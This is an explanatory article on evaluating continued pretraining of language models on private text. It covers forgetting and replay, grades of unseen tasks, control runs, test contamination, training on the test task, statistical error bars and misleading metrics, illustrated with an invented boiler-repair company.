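# Does continued pretraining on private data generalise to unseen tasks and datasets? The evidence and how it is measured

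## Training a general model further on private text, and what "unseen" can mean

Continued pretraining is the further training of a pretrained language model on raw text, usually by the same method used to pretrain it. When the text comes from one field or one organisation, the practice is also called domain-adaptive pretraining. Companies, hospitals and publishers use it to fit a general model to their own phone calls, product listings, clinical notes or news articles. They hope the adapted model will do better on all the work they might give it, including tasks for which they have no training examples.

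### How the training works

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, billions of them in most current models. Pretraining sets those numbers. Developers start from random values, run the model over an enormous body of mostly public text, and after each batch adjust the parameters slightly, so that the tokens that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, training reduces the next-token loss, which Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, write as

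$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token at position $t$, given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Continued pretraining applies the same training formula to different text. It starts from the parameters of a finished model, called the base model, and produces an adapted model. (Practitioners also use "base" for any model that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions.) Developers often change the parameters in smaller steps than in the original training, to avoid overwriting too much. At eBay, Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce*, continued the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 models with a maximum step size one tenth of Meta's. They used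 480 graphics processors, while Meta used 16,000 to train recent Llama 3 models from scratch. This difference is the main reason firms adapt existing models instead of building their own.

The usual name for the practice comes from *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had already continued pretraining on specialist text, but one field at a time and from models with smaller and less varied training data. *Don't Stop Pretraining* took RoBERTa, a model that learned from 160 gigabytes of English by filling in masked words, and trained it further on four separate bodies of text: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. The resulting models were then fine-tuned on two classification tasks per field, and scores rose on most of them. Companies have since used the method largely on small models because they are cheaper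 to run, which matters to a firm that pays for computing each time it summarises a customer call. *DACP* (Fu, Khasanova and colleagues, 2025), from the business phone company Dialpad, gives this as the reason for preferring models below ten billion parameters. It adds that small models in particular can do much worse when the input differs from their original training text. Human-written training examples are scarce and costly, and privacy concerns limit the use of an outside model to produce them, but a phone company already has millions of raw transcripts. Google has also adapted a large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about a trillion tokens of internal engineering data.

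### Fine-tuning, instruction tuning and retrieval

Larkfield, an invented company, repairs boilers and keeps transcripts of several million customer calls. If it continues pretraining a model on those transcripts, the model practises predicting the next word of a call and picks up part names, fault codes and how such calls usually go. It gets no practice at summarising, because callers and agents do not summarise their calls for each other. *DACIP-RC* (Khasanova, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that raw transcripts alone can teach a model to do tasks about transcripts.

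Fine-tuning is later training on examples of particular tasks with their desired outputs. Larkfield's staff might write summaries of five thousand calls, and training would raise the probability the model assigns to each summary given its transcript. This teaches the task directly but narrowly. Khasanova and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to write short paragraphs, which may do badly when a manager asks for bullet points.

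Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as a written request, so that the model also follows kinds of requests that were not in the training set. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, for which they rewrote more than sixty existing datasets as instructions, using ten templates for each. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) point out in *Reading the News*, their study of a Swedish newspaper archive, that continued pretraining on raw text can largely erase this ability. Some developers therefore continue pretraining from a model without instruction tuning and fine-tune it afterwards. Others start from an instruction-tuned model and then restore the ability, as in the medical study *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), which follows a recipe that blends the adapted model's parameters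 with those of the original. The choice affects how to interpret a score, which can change because the model has become better or worse at following requests, even if its knowledge of the field has not changed.

The line between continued pretraining and fine-tuning is not always clear. Khasanova and colleagues had another model write exercises with answers about each transcript, and trained on those. Kini, Chandra and colleagues at Google turned past code reviews into pairs of a reviewer's comment and the edit that resolved it, and mixed them into a stage they call mid-training (*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, 2026). The more task examples like these a training run contains, the less safe it is to assume that a later test task is new to the model.

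Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When a Larkfield engineer asks about a fault code, a search system finds passages in the manuals and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies whose model must answer questions about documents that its vendor did not train on. It also warns that when the search returns the wrong passage, the model quotes it accurately and gives a wrong answer.

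Retrieval has done well against continued pretraining as a way to supply facts. Yang and colleagues wrote over 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, each requiring the model to combine several facts, and tested three models whose training data ended before those events. One of the three, Mistral-7B, scored as follows.

| Mistral-7B on questions about 2024 events | Accuracy |
|---|---|
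| Unchanged | 27.6% |
| After continued pretraining on the event articles | 32.0% |
| Unchanged, with retrieval | 65.4% |
| After fine-tuning on other questions from the same articles | 81.3% |

The continued pretraining in this experiment was light, since it updated only small matrices added to the model, and the fine-tuned model had been trained on questions about the events in the test. By contrast, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) used heavier continued pretraining, on a large synthetic corpus derived from a small set of documents. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on questions about those documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, with no access to them at test time. The gain was over 80% of the improvement from retrieval, and the adapted model with retrieval beat the original with retrieval. A model probably needs training on many wordings of a fact before it can use it, although the two experiments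 differ in other ways too.

Retrieval helps less when the answer is not in a document. When Larkfield wants a call summarised, the whole call is already in the prompt. But the model may be unfamiliar with calls of that kind, and continued pretraining is supposed to give it that familiarity.

### Forgetting and replay

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities caused by further training. The parameters that encode Larkfield's fault codes also encode the model's other abilities, and the next-token loss on boiler calls doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at arithmetic or French. Forgetting was severe in the Google team's first attempt, which continued pretraining from the finished Gemini model. The model's score on a set of competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%, and its score on data science tasks fell from 45.8% to 11.9%.

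The common remedy is replay, in which developers mix general text into continued pretraining to help the model retain what it learned earlier. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) finds replay simple, widely used and often effective. Kini and colleagues added some of Gemini's original training data and also started from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before pretraining ended. The two scores recovered to 12.0% and 39.0%, still below their original levels. They report the two changes together, so it is unknown how much of the recovery came from replay.

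Few organisations have the original training data to replay, so most use openly available text instead, in widely varying amounts. Borggren and colleagues cite work in which 1% was enough, whereas eBay and Dialpad each made half of the mixture general text. Herold and colleagues chose so high a share for eBay because product listings look very unlike ordinary prose. A fixed share may be the wrong approach. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting differs between abilities and changes during training, so they adjust the replayed text as forgetting appears.

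Forgetting affects performance on unseen tasks because these tasks rely on the general ability the model still has. An adapted model can therefore answer questions about boilers better than its base model and still do worse on a request it wasn't trained for.

### Why private text is a special case

The base model has probably not seen the private text. Public training sets do not contain Google's internal libraries or Larkfield's calls, so a model can learn more from them than from additional web pages. In *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), all seven models tested scored below 0.3 for correctness on factual questions that required knowledge internal to a company, which gives some idea of the gap.

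Not all of this text is equally private. Much of eBay's text consists of listings and reviews that anyone could read on its website. The Swedish articles appeared in newspapers and magazines from 1991 onwards, and Borggren and colleagues could not determine how many were already in the base model's training data, because its maker does not disclose that data. If a model has already trained on the text, a small gain from further training on it is weak evidence of how much new text would help.

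Outsiders cannot inspect private text either. Dialpad withholds its transcripts to protect the people in them, and Bonnier News, which owns the Swedish archive, has not released its data, code or models. A reader who suspects that test items leaked into the training text can only rely on the company's description of how it separated them.

The public benchmarks that outsiders could use to compare models seldom resemble the private work. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) contains both public and internal datasets. For question answering, the ranking of models on public data alone had a correlation of 0.877 with the full ranking, where 1 would mean the same order, but about 41% of the models moved by five places or more. The full ranking also includes the public data, so rankings from public and internal tests taken separately probably agree less than this. Borggren and colleagues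 also found that their model's gains on editorial tasks mostly did not show up on an existing Swedish benchmark.

### Five grades of "unseen"

For decades researchers tested generalisation by randomly splitting one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed over 400 papers on the subject and concluded that a high score on such a split does not imply good performance elsewhere. They classify tests by what changes between training and testing, such as the task, the domain or the period. For a model trained further on private text, these distinctions give roughly five levels of distance between the training and test data.

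Suppose Larkfield continues pretraining on its calls up to the end of 2024 and then fine-tunes the model on its five thousand written summaries.

1. New examples of a trained task. Larkfield holds back five hundred more calls that its staff have summarised. The callers, the transcription software and the habits of the summary writers are all the same as in training. A good score rules out mere memorising of the examples, but the model may have learned little beyond the house style.

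2. A new dataset for the same task. Another office of the company has compiled its own call summaries, with different transcription software and different instructions to the writers. Tricks that suited only the first collection stop working.

3. A new task in the same field. A manager asks for a list of everything the agent promised to do after the call, and the fine-tuning set contained no such lists. How new this is depends on the definition of a task. Wei and colleagues count a dataset as unseen only if training included no dataset of the same type, and when they tested whether one sentence follows from another they also removed paraphrasing from the training set as too similar. Fu and colleagues treat lists of promised actions as a form of summary, and on that view Larkfield's new task is hardly new.

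4. The same task at a later date or another institution. Larkfield summarises calls from 2026, by which time it also installs heat pumps, or lends the model to a plumbing firm. The request has not changed, but the world that the calls describe has. In medicine, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, examined one task, predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within thirty days, hospital by hospital.

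5. A task in another field. Larkfield's lawyers ask the model to sort the clauses of a lease. Nothing in the boiler calls bears on this, so an improvement would point to some general benefit of the extra training, and a decline would point to forgetting.

The order is approximate. Calls from the following January may differ less from the training data than another office's summaries do, and a public dataset usually comes from a different institution and was collected in a different way. Fields also overlap. For example, Gururangan and colleagues found that product reviews and news articles share 40% of their most frequent words.

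A test item can also be unseen at one stage of training but seen at another. Larkfield held five hundred calls back from fine-tuning, but unless someone also removed their transcripts from the continued pretraining text, the adapted model has already trained on the full transcripts, though not on the summaries. Borggren and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting their test articles from the training corpus. Items from a public dataset may also have been in the base model's original pretraining data, which Larkfield cannot search.

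## The comparisons that separate transfer from overfitting

Transfer is improvement on a task or dataset that training did not cover, while overfitting is improvement limited to the training data and very similar tests. Neither a single score from an adapted model nor a comparison with another company's model can distinguish the two. The smallest design that can do so compares the adapted model with its own base model. It tests each model before and after the same fine-tuning, on one test that resembles the fine-tuning examples and one that doesn't, which gives eight scores.

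### The eight scores

Larkfield fine-tunes its adapted model on the five thousand staff summaries, and the staff then accept 80% of the summaries it writes for held-back calls. Fine-tuning alone might explain this, so Larkfield gives the base model the same fine-tuning, and the staff accept 74% of its summaries. The six-point difference suggests that continued pretraining helped, at least on calls and summaries like those in the fine-tuning set.

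For the outside test, Larkfield asks both models to list everything the agent promised to do, a task that is not in the fine-tuning set. After fine-tuning, the adapted model gets 57% of the lists right and the base model 50%. Whether this seven-point lead shows transfer depends on how the two models scored before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on summaries can make a model worse at lists. The table gives the inside scores and three invented versions of the outside scores. The first and third versions have the same scores after fine-tuning, 50% and 57%.

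| | Base, before fine-tuning | Base, after | Adapted, before fine-tuning | Adapted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside test: summaries | 52 | 74 | 55 | 80 |
| Outside test: lists, with transfer | 48 | 50 | 54 | 57 |
| Outside test: lists, with overfitting | 48 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Outside test: lists, with less damage | 59 | 50 | 59 | 57 |

With transfer, the adapted model is six points ahead of the base model on lists before fine-tuning and stays ahead afterwards. With overfitting, it is better at summaries but no better at lists, before or after fine-tuning. In the last row, the two models start with equal scores on lists. Fine-tuning then lowers the base model's score by nine points and the adapted model's by two, so the adapted model leads only because its score fell less.

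Write $B_0$ and $B_1$ for the base model's outside score before and after fine-tuning, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the adapted model's. The final gap splits into two parts:

$$A_1 - B_1 = (A_0 - B_0) + \big[(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)\big]$$

In the transfer row this is $7 = 6 + (3 - 2)$, and in the less-damage row it is $7 = 0 + (-2 + 9)$. A positive bracket can mean transfer as well as less damage. If both models had started at 48 and fine-tuning had raised the base model to 50 and the adapted model to 57, the bracket would be positive because the adapted model had learned more from the same examples.

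Losing less is still useful to a company that has to fine-tune anyway, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything about promises from boiler calls. Gentler fine-tuning might protect the base model just as well. There is also no reason to expect two models with different amounts of training to respond to fine-tuning in the same way. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) studies this with part of the same design. It takes checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of three open models, fine-tunes each checkpoint, and scores it on the fine-tuning task and ten general benchmarks.

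A model's score can also fall after fine-tuning because of how it answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, and all twelve versions they checked seemed to have lost about three points on commonsense questions. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Similarly, before fine-tuning, a base model that is not instruction-tuned may fail at lists because it doesn't follow the request, so Larkfield should put a few worked examples in the prompt for both models.

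The outside test also has to come from a different source. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on copies and rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they held out. It stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark they used as a control. A team that tested only on the held-out half of MuSR would have reported strong generalisation. The control is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test that hard could hide a modest gain.

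### Control runs

The eight scores can show that the adapted model does better on the outside test, but not that the private text caused the improvement, because extra training on other text might have helped too. Three controls address the other explanations.

In the first comparison, Larkfield continues pretraining the base model on the same number of tokens of general text, with the same schedule and no boiler calls. If this model does as well as the adapted one, the extra training explains the gain. The schedule matters because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which tends to improve a model whatever the text. In *Climate-ModernBERT* (Yu, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the final adapted models had been through this phase but the main baseline had not, so the reported gain of 2.8 points mixes the effects of climate text and the schedule.

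The second control uses text from an irrelevant field, such as property law, in the same amount and with the same share of replay. Unlike general text, which covers a little of everything, including some home repair, law reports pull the model towards one narrow style. If training on them improves Larkfield's model as much as training on boiler calls, the benefit comes from something that specialist collections have in common, or from a change in how the model responds to fine-tuning.

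Suppose the outside scores after fine-tuning are 50 for the base model, 53 with general text, 51 with law and 57 with boiler calls. Then three of the seven points gained would have come from additional training of any sort, and about four from Larkfield's own calls.

The third control is equal effort in fine-tuning. Both models need the same examples and the same number of attempts at finding good settings, but not necessarily the same settings, since the best step size for one may be poor for the other. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* tunes the step size separately for each version and keeps the one with the best score on the fine-tuning task, so the outside tests don't influence the choice. Prompts need the same care. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) found that giving every model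 one fixed prompt and not testing for significance can make medical adaptation look better than it is.

### Leaks between the training text and the test

A test counts as outside only if its data was kept out of every stage of training. Test calls left in the continued pretraining text are the most direct leak, and they favour the adapted model because the base model never trained on them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes two cases. If the text contains both the test input and its answer, a model can copy the answer, which makes the test invalid. The problem is milder when only the input appears, but the result can still mislead, particularly in zero-shot and few-shot tests. In C4, a large cleaned collection of web pages, the share of test inputs that appeared in the text ranged from under 2% to over 50% across datasets.

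Searching for exact matches misses duplicates that have been reworded. A Larkfield customer may ring twice about the same fault, and an agent may retell a call in an email. Developers commonly look only for shared runs of words, often thirteen in a row. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates, items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They tested the filters from several published models, and none removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Only about 4 in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, but when the team fine-tuned models on data containing reworded MuSR questions at that rate, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on items that were only close to MuSR in content had almost no effect. For domain adaptation, this means that text on the same subject as the test is not in itself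 a leak.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a more thorough check, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by searching for exact shared passages, retrieving near duplicates and judging similarity in meaning. Larkfield could do the same with its own archive.

Public benchmarks also leak through the web text in the base model's original pretraining. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, reports test items from three benchmarks in a web crawl from early 2025: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and SWE-bench (software repair tasks). The base and adapted models both inherit such a leak, so it doesn't automatically favour either. It may hide a real gain by pushing both scores towards the maximum, and it can make adaptation look harmful if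 continued pretraining causes the model to forget memorised answers.

A leak through replay text is worse for the comparison because only the adapted model trains on that text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched four web corpora for overlap with twelve benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks, including MMLU, overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages and an obvious candidate for replay. The overlap was in the background passages, not the answers. Deleting 163 matching test items changed the larger model's measured advantage only from 2.05 to 2.10 points, so shared wording doesn't prove that a score is too high. Larkfield can check for this leak with the general-text control if the control run includes the same replay text.

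The last leak can happen even when the training text contains no test items. Larkfield tries ten mixtures of calls and general text, scores each on the outside test, and reports the best, which fits the model to the test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a deliberate form of this, selecting pretraining data to match each of ten benchmarks in turn. Each resulting model came first, or tied for first, on the benchmark it targeted, but some did worse on others. The data chosen for Winogrande, a test of language understanding, improved scores on another language test and lowered them on knowledge tests such as MMLU.

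Chance also inflates the best mixture's score. If all ten mixtures are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above the true level. Larkfield should therefore choose its mixture on one set of tests, then use the outside test only once, and report how many mixtures it tried.

### Training on the test task

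After every call, Larkfield's agents type a short note headed "To do", and the archive contains these notes along with the transcripts. Although no test item has leaked, the adapted model has seen hundreds of thousands of lists of promises in the format that the outside test requires, while the base model has seen few or none.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their term, "training on the test task", covers any use of knowledge about the test tasks during training. They don't consider it cheating, but they argue that it makes scores hard to compare. They tested 56 base models (models without instruction tuning). For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.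 The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards they found no significant difference between newer and older models.

A further experiment showed that memorised test questions are an unlikely explanation. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method. They had a large advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options. That advantage disappeared after equal fine-tuning, so it came from the newer models being better at the format.

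Larkfield can apply their remedy by fine-tuning both models on the same few thousand "To do" notes and testing them on lists again. If the seven-point gap closes, the adapted model had mostly learned from the archive what such a list looks like. If the gap remains, the adapted model probably understands the calls better. Lists are no longer an unseen task after this fine-tuning, so the result can supplement the eight scores but not replace them.

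Familiarity with the format is a useful result of continued pretraining for Larkfield, because it wants the lists. But a gain from "To do" notes is weak evidence of improvement on tasks whose outputs appear nowhere in the archive, and those are the tasks for which a company has no examples and no other way to prepare the model.

The adjustment requires suitable examples, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that training on proprietary task data may be difficult to correct for. An outsider checking Larkfield's claim, for example, has no "To do" notes to use for the adjustment. The choice of examples also affects the score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 problems from each of several collections. Its score on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on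 the collection.

Wang and Heckel's method trains a model first on a single example with its answer, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the model for agreeing with the answer it gives most often. Before this training, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led their base by 27 points on average. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished. Models trained on the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage, so the method does not remove every difference. The experiments tested fine-tuning, not continued pretraining on raw text, but they show how much of a reported gain can come from practice at the task.

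### Whether a later test date is enough

Testing on material that did not exist when training ended is a simple protection against leaks. For Larkfield, that means using calls made after the last date in any of its training text, including the base model's original data and the replay text. No model can have memorised those calls, although a new call can still follow an old script almost word for word.

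A model may still be familiar with the kind of data in a test set collected after its release, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) argue in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*. They tested six pretrained time-series models, which predict numbers, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and do not read text. The test data were observations from 2026, made after the newest model's release. The pretrained models outperformed classical methods most on weekly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, where their error was 28% lower. The developers of TimesFM, one family of forecasters, say such counts make up most of its training data.

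Wikipedia traffic might be easy for all pretrained models, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi also compared TimesFM with a rival family, Chronos, on identical series. When they ranked the six models on each series, TimesFM was 0.53 places ahead of Chronos on Wikipedia but only 0.09 places ahead in the other four domains. They call the effect modest and describe it as an association, since a single corpus and a single matching domain can't establish the cause. Language models may not behave the same way, but the same reasoning applies to Larkfield, whose 2026 calls involve much the same boilers, scripts and transcription software as its 2024 calls.

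Testing on later calls from Larkfield is therefore the right way to check whether the model will keep working on its own calls, but it is weak evidence about how the model will do on the plumbing firm's calls. To test that, Larkfield needs data from another source, preferably also from a later date.

### How many test items it takes

Any test is a sample of the items that Larkfield could have used, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Both models answer the same items, so the comparison can work item by item. Let $d_i$ be the adapted model's score on item $i$ minus the base model's. With right and wrong answers, $d_i$ is 1 if only the adapted model is right, −1 if only the base model is right, and 0 if they agree. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ over $n$ items as

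$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The range $\bar d \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$ is a 95% confidence interval.

In the earlier example, suppose the test has 300 calls, and the base model gets 150 lists right (50%) and the adapted model 171 (57%). If only the adapted model is right on 51 calls and only the base model on 30, the formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate tests gives 4.1 points, because it ignores that many calls are easy or hard for both models. The table also covers a three-point gap and a test of 3,000 calls, with exactly one model right on 27% of calls in every case.

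| Test items | Gap | Standard error, unpaired | Standard error, paired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 points | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 to 12.8 |
| 3,000 | 7 points | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.2 to 8.8 |
| 300 | 3 points | 4.1 | 3.0 | −2.9 to 8.9 |
| 3,000 | 3 points | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 to 4.9 |

With 300 items, only the paired method detects the seven-point gap, and neither method detects a three-point gap. By Miller's sample-size formula, Larkfield would need about 2,350 calls for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Miller's example requires 969 questions because it assumes that the two models' scores differ less from item to item.

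The paired bootstrap produces the same kind of interval by simulation. A computer draws 300 calls at random, with replacement, from the 300 in the test, so some calls appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' scores for each call together and calculates the gap between the models. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. For plain accuracy, this interval will be close to the formula's, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary there. It is more useful for scores that are not simple averages over items.

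Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that error bars from formulas like Miller's are inadequate below a few hundred items, which puts a 300-item test near the limit. Asking several questions about the same source can also make error bars too small, whatever the size of the test. If Larkfield asks five questions about each of 60 calls, it has 300 questions but far fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence. Its bootstrap should then resample whole calls rather than single questions. Miller measured the effect of grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it.

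Sample size also limits any claim of overfitting. Suppose the gap on summaries is clearly above zero and the gap on lists is zero, with an interval from −6 to 6. The adapted model may have learned nothing about lists, or it may have improved by five points and the test was too small to detect it. Concluding that there was no transfer requires an interval narrow enough to exclude any gain that would matter.

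### Variation between training runs

Chance in training is another source of error, and adding test items cannot remove it. The order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters depend on a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different model. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. Larkfield needs only the first kind to decide whether to install the model it has, but it needs the second to claim that continued pretraining on call transcripts works.

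After weeks of comparing training recipes for their Greek models, Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one fine-tuning run with three seeds and changed nothing else. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between recipes that they had been interpreting, and five of their conclusions no longer held. They estimated that sampling error on a 1,000-item test was about 3.4 points either way. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, they calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for 3.2 points. That standard deviation came from only three runs, so the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

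If the runs of both models vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and Larkfield trains each model $k$ times and averages the scores, the total standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}$$

With 3,000 test items, one run of each model and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, the standard error of the gap is 3.0 points. The interval for the seven-point gap is again 1.2 to 12.8, as wide as with 300 items and no variation between runs. Five runs of each model would narrow it to 3.9 to 10.1. Sellam and colleagues extend the bootstrap to this case by randomly drawing both training runs and test items, which they could do because they had trained the same model 25 times.

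Few companies will repeat continued pretraining even five times. Repeating the fine-tuning takes much less compute, and Yu and colleagues used ten seeds for four of their climate models, but this captures only the variation that arises in fine-tuning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a small and fairly reassuring experiment on variation from the continued pretraining itself. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% of the way through training and finished the run three times with different data from the same source. The average over ten tasks was 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. Scores on individual tasks varied more, one of them from 63.1 to 64.8, so a gain of a point or two on one task after a single run is weak evidence of transfer.

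## What the scores measure and how they mislead

Testing on more items and repeating the training runs can confirm that the adapted model really scores higher than its base model. The adapted model may still be no better at the work, because every common score can rise for other reasons, such as longer answers or a more familiar style.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average next-token loss over the text's $T$ tokens:

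$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a sentence. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Continued pretraining on Larkfield's calls will normally lower perplexity on held-out calls. Perplexity gives every token equal weight, so some of that reduction comes from greetings, hold messages and the transcription software's usual errors. Only a few tokens in a call determine whether a list of promises is right, so perplexity can fall without any gain on tasks. At eBay, it diverged from the benchmark scores.

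*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) gives a general reason for such mismatches on multiple-choice questions. It splits the loss on a correct answer into the loss from giving one of the listed options at all, the loss from choosing the right one, and the loss from spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part.

Perplexities are also comparable only if both models use the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose another model splits the same sentence into eight tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity is the eighth root of 256, which is 2, although its prediction was no better. *Can Perplexity Predict Finetuning Performance?* (Luitel, Bekoju and colleagues, 2025) reports that finer splitting consistently lowers perplexity. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which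 a tokeniser breaks an unfamiliar script into single bytes, and perplexity drops although the model has not learned the language.

Many researchers instead report bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Both models in the example have a total loss of 8 bits on the sentence, so they tie. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats this measure as directly comparable across tokenisers, but Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree. They scored untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary equal probability. These models should tie because they have learned nothing, but on English web text the model with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. They also examined one network trained with 85 different tokenisers, and the strongest correlation between bits per byte and task score on any of four benchmarks was −0.30.

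This does not affect Larkfield's comparison if the adapted model keeps its base model's tokeniser. It does matter when a company claims that its model predicts the company's text better than a rival model from another family does.

### Scores for generated text

ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that a generated summary shares with a reference summary written by a person (*ROUGE*, 2004). ROUGE-1 uses single words, ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Precision ($P$) is the share of the generated words that match the reference, and recall ($R$) is the share of the reference words that the summary contains. Papers often combine the two as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

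Suppose Larkfield's reference summary is "The boiler shows fault code E4 and an engineer will visit on Tuesday." The table gives precision, recall and the two $F_1$ scores, all multiplied by 100, for three other summaries.

| Generated summary | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler fault E4. Engineer visit Tuesday. | 100 | 46 | 63 | 0 |
| The boiler shows a fault code, which is E4, and an engineer will come for a visit on Tuesday. | 68 | 100 | 81 | 60 |
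| The boiler shows fault code E4 and an engineer will visit on Thursday. | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

The first two summaries contain the same facts, but the longer one scores 18 points higher on ROUGE-1 and 60 points higher on ROUGE-2. The third gives the wrong day but scores higher than both. If continued pretraining makes a model's summaries more like the staff's in length and phrasing, ROUGE will rise even if the summaries are no more accurate.

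The chrF score applies the same idea to short sequences of characters, so an inflected or compound word can get partial credit. This is useful in Swedish. Borggren and colleagues score headlines, opening paragraphs and summaries with a version called chrF3++, which also counts words and word pairs and gives recall three times the importance of precision. A long headline can therefore score higher than a better short one by including more of the reference.

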